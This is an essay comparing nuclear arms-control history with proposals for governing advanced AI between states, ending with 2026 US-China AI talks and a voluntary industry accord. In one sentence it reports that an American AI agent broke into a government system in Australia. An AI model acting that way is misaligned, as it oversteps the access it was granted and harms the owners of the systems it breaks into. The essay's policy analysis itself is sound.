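The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to build any and accepted safeguards, and in return they could get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

Nearly every country has joined, but it is hard to say how much the treaty itself achieved. The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval published in Russian lists other reasons why countries did not build nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure. Cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to build it. Even China and France, two of the five recognised nuclear powers,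 did not join until 1992.

This suggests that the treaty worked best when a superpower enforced it. But the treaty also gave the superpowers a rule to enforce, and gave cautious governments some reason to believe their neighbours would refrain too.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that technology and training from "Atoms for Peace", the sharing scheme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

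The Google DeepMind researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed that only states with strong enough domestic regulation should have powerful chips. A state that broke the rules would lose its supply, which would reduce the gain from cheating. But this threat is weaker against a country that makes its own chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were building up their own supply. He also thinks they are many years behind.

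An AI bargain modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have to include China among the countries allowed to have advanced AI, because otherwise China could sell chips to all the excluded countries. Those countries could also download recent open-weight models, a problem that had no equivalent for nuclear weapons under the treaty.

### Limits between two rivals

The 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side used its own satellites to check that the other was complying, and both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

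The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by abolishing the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors also spent years at the gates of one missile plant in each country, checking what came out.

SALT I and the INF Treaty both had weaknesses that matter for AI. SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted more warheads and their arsenals kept growing. An AI treaty that limited chips would likewise encourage developers to get more out of each one. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation, and although American intelligence had found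 what it considered clear evidence, the United States had no way to make Russia give the missile up.

CNAS thinks these treaties were able to have complicated rules partly because only two countries had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same advantages and would cover most of the developers that matter. It would also have to restrict the release of open weights, because otherwise developers in other countries could build on the last model released in either country.

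The gain from cheating would be larger with AI than it was with missiles. A few hundred hidden missiles would not have saved either superpower from retaliation, but neither country knows what a secret lead in AI might be worth. This is a reason to start by controlling something less valuable. The superpowers did this when they applied inspections to intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones.

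### Threatening sabotage

The proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly interfering with training, and could move on to overt cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. A state that expected this would not try. The three think AI projects are already vulnerable enough for this deterrence to exist. They want governments to stabilise it by explaining in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centres away from cities.

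Mutual assured destruction has a mixed record. The nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, but the *Foreign Affairs* essay describes how close they came during the Cuban missile crisis. A Soviet submarine almost fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons.

MAIM would be harder to manage than nuclear deterrence. Nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion, and the victim retaliates afterwards. A state that practises MAIM has to act beforehand, on evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence, and internal deployment hides much of that evidence. The state may act too late if it waits for proof, but acting on suspicion could mean attacking a nuclear power by mistake. Hacking a rival's training run may not achieve much, because developers save copies of the weights as they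 go. Bombing the chips would set them back further, but it could start a war.

Attacks on nuclear reactors are a closer precedent. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but some historians think the attack led Saddam Hussein to put far more money and people into the secret programme that inspectors later missed. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 had no such result. Neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China can.

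Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reduces the gain from racing ahead and doesn't require anyone to sign an agreement. But it is weak against hidden work because it relies entirely on espionage, and a developer that expects sabotage has more reason to hide.

### Banning superintelligence before it exists

Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence, because nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people. He thinks governments could enforce it while a few companies dominate the chip supply and satellites can see the data centres. The Federation of American Scientists used free images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But he warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. The efficiency calculation above raises the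 same concern.

People with very different politics support the idea. In 2025, Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both called for such a ban. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers want binding limits.

The most encouraging nuclear precedents are bans on things that no country had yet done. A 1967 treaty prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1971 treaty prohibited them on the seabed. No country has openly broken either, though in 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. CNAS points out that a weapon can be easier to ban before armed forces rely on it. But CNAS also finds that arms control works best for weapons of limited value, and the superpowers could do without bombs in orbit because they had missiles on land. In 2017 the United Nations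 adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

A superintelligence ban would therefore depend on whether governments think building superintelligence is in their interest. Miotti says it is in no country's interest for anyone to build it, even the country itself. If every government believed that, none would want to cheat. But a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would be tempted to build one despite the ban.

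The treaty would also need to define what it prohibits. Inspectors can't test whether a model is superintelligent until somebody has trained it, so the treaty would have to prohibit something they can measure earlier, such as training runs above a certain size.

| Proposal | Record of the nuclear precedent | Does it include everyone who can build it? | Can it find hidden work without exposing secrets? | Does it reduce the gain from cheating? |
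|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | IAEA: missed secret plants, then improved after 1991 | Only if the US and China admit inspectors | Partly: it can count declared chips, but needs new hardware to see what they do | Only by discovering it sooner |
| Bargain with have-nots | Non-Proliferation Treaty: nearly universal, but four states outside it have the bomb | Only if China is among the haves | As for the inspection agency | Yes, for countries that need imported chips |
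| Limits between two rivals | SALT and INF: real limits, with loopholes and an eventual collapse | Most frontier developers, for now | Satellites can find large sites, but not secret use of them | Little, unless the limits cover something of modest value |
| Threat of sabotage | Mutual assured destruction: no nuclear war, several near misses | Yes, if their rivals are able to attack them | No: it relies on spying and encourages hiding | Yes, if the threat is believable |
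| Ban on superintelligence | Held for orbit and the seabed; nuclear states refused a general ban | It would have to | Only while training needs huge data centres | Only if governments expect superintelligence to harm its owner |

### The case against nuclear models

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to the whole approach for three reasons. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Second, suppliers can't withhold any AI input the way they withhold enriched uranium, because chips are smuggled, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Finally, even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article describes the IAEA system as an export cartel, which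 works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. It argues instead for AI standards set by bodies like the one that sets international aviation rules.

Dodge and Hochberg think China would cheat on a treaty. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies didn't. China is also behind, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. Inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can help a lawyer or a criminal without any visible change. Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise. They cite estimates that the West's control of such inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

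The *Foreign Affairs* essay emphasises the political differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments built the bomb and still control it, but private companies build AI for profit, faster than states can regulate it. There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to turn fear into action.

Some of these objections have good answers. The IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors, and the inspectors who enforce the ban on chemical weapons have carried out thousands of inspections at commercial plants. Slow negotiation is a bigger obstacle than private ownership. The INF talks took about six years, including a long interruption, and a limit on compute would be out of date well before talks that long ended.

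A treaty also doesn't need to count uses if it can count chips. Dodge and Hochberg's policy requires counting chips, because they want to control even "the chips already in the wild", and nobody can do that without knowing where the chips are. Tracking them would be easier with China's cooperation. By their own account, Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section in which they call inspection impossible. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is another reason to check the details. AI Frontiers has also published the opposite view, that the United States and China could give auditors full access to the main AI companies. This would need no new hardware, but detecting cheating this way would mean giving up almost all secrecy.

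If the value of AI does rise gradually, agreements become easier in one way, because they could tolerate small violations. A country that slightly exceeds a limit on AI gains only a little, while one that hides a single bomb may gain a great deal. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might instead give its first owner a lasting advantage.

The objection that China would cheat is harder to answer. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems detected every known serious violation, but his list would not include any that nobody noticed. Detection may also not be enough. In Dodge and Hochberg's example, other governments knew between the wars that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles, but they didn't stop it. An AI agreement should therefore settle in advance what happens to a country that cheats.

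The critics' alternatives have problems too. Despite existing chip controls, the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones. Aviation standards work because an airline that ignores them can't land abroad, but a government that wants a secret advantage in AI doesn't need other countries' permission to pursue it. Kreps and colleagues also think traditional arms control is ill-suited to very advanced AI, and suggest an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications, but the two would be as hard to tell apart under a cartel as under other proposals.

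### The White House Accord and the hotline with China

Governments have agreed to much more modest measures. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and there is no set penalty for a company that breaks its promise. It doesn't cover Chinese developers. Its main value for arms control may be in teaching auditors what they need to see inside a frontier company.

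A few days earlier, Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Fujimoto and Benz would call these confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what anyone builds. A nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles.

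The incident channel could be useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government system, as one did in Australia, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments haven't said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what counts as an incident, and whether a stolen model would.

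The US and Chinese governments don't use the same name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because "artificial means it's fake". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence would have to account for Trump's use of the word for all AI.

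After the September summit, Trump said he did not want to "open it up" to China because the United States was at least a year ahead, and perhaps two. Epoch puts the gap at four to six months. If Epoch is closer to the truth, Trump may be refusing to bargain over an advantage he doesn't have, as Baruch did in 1946. However, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that Trump's confidence also makes him more willing to talk. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

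The November meetings produced little in writing. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China was threatening to retaliate.

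The most specific result was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced it on television, but it appeared in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has said which decisions it covers or how anyone would check compliance. The understanding is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement appeared in an official statement.

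The formal AI dialogue was due to follow the summit, and United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed it for November 27. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led the first round in September. The outcome of the November round is not yet clear.
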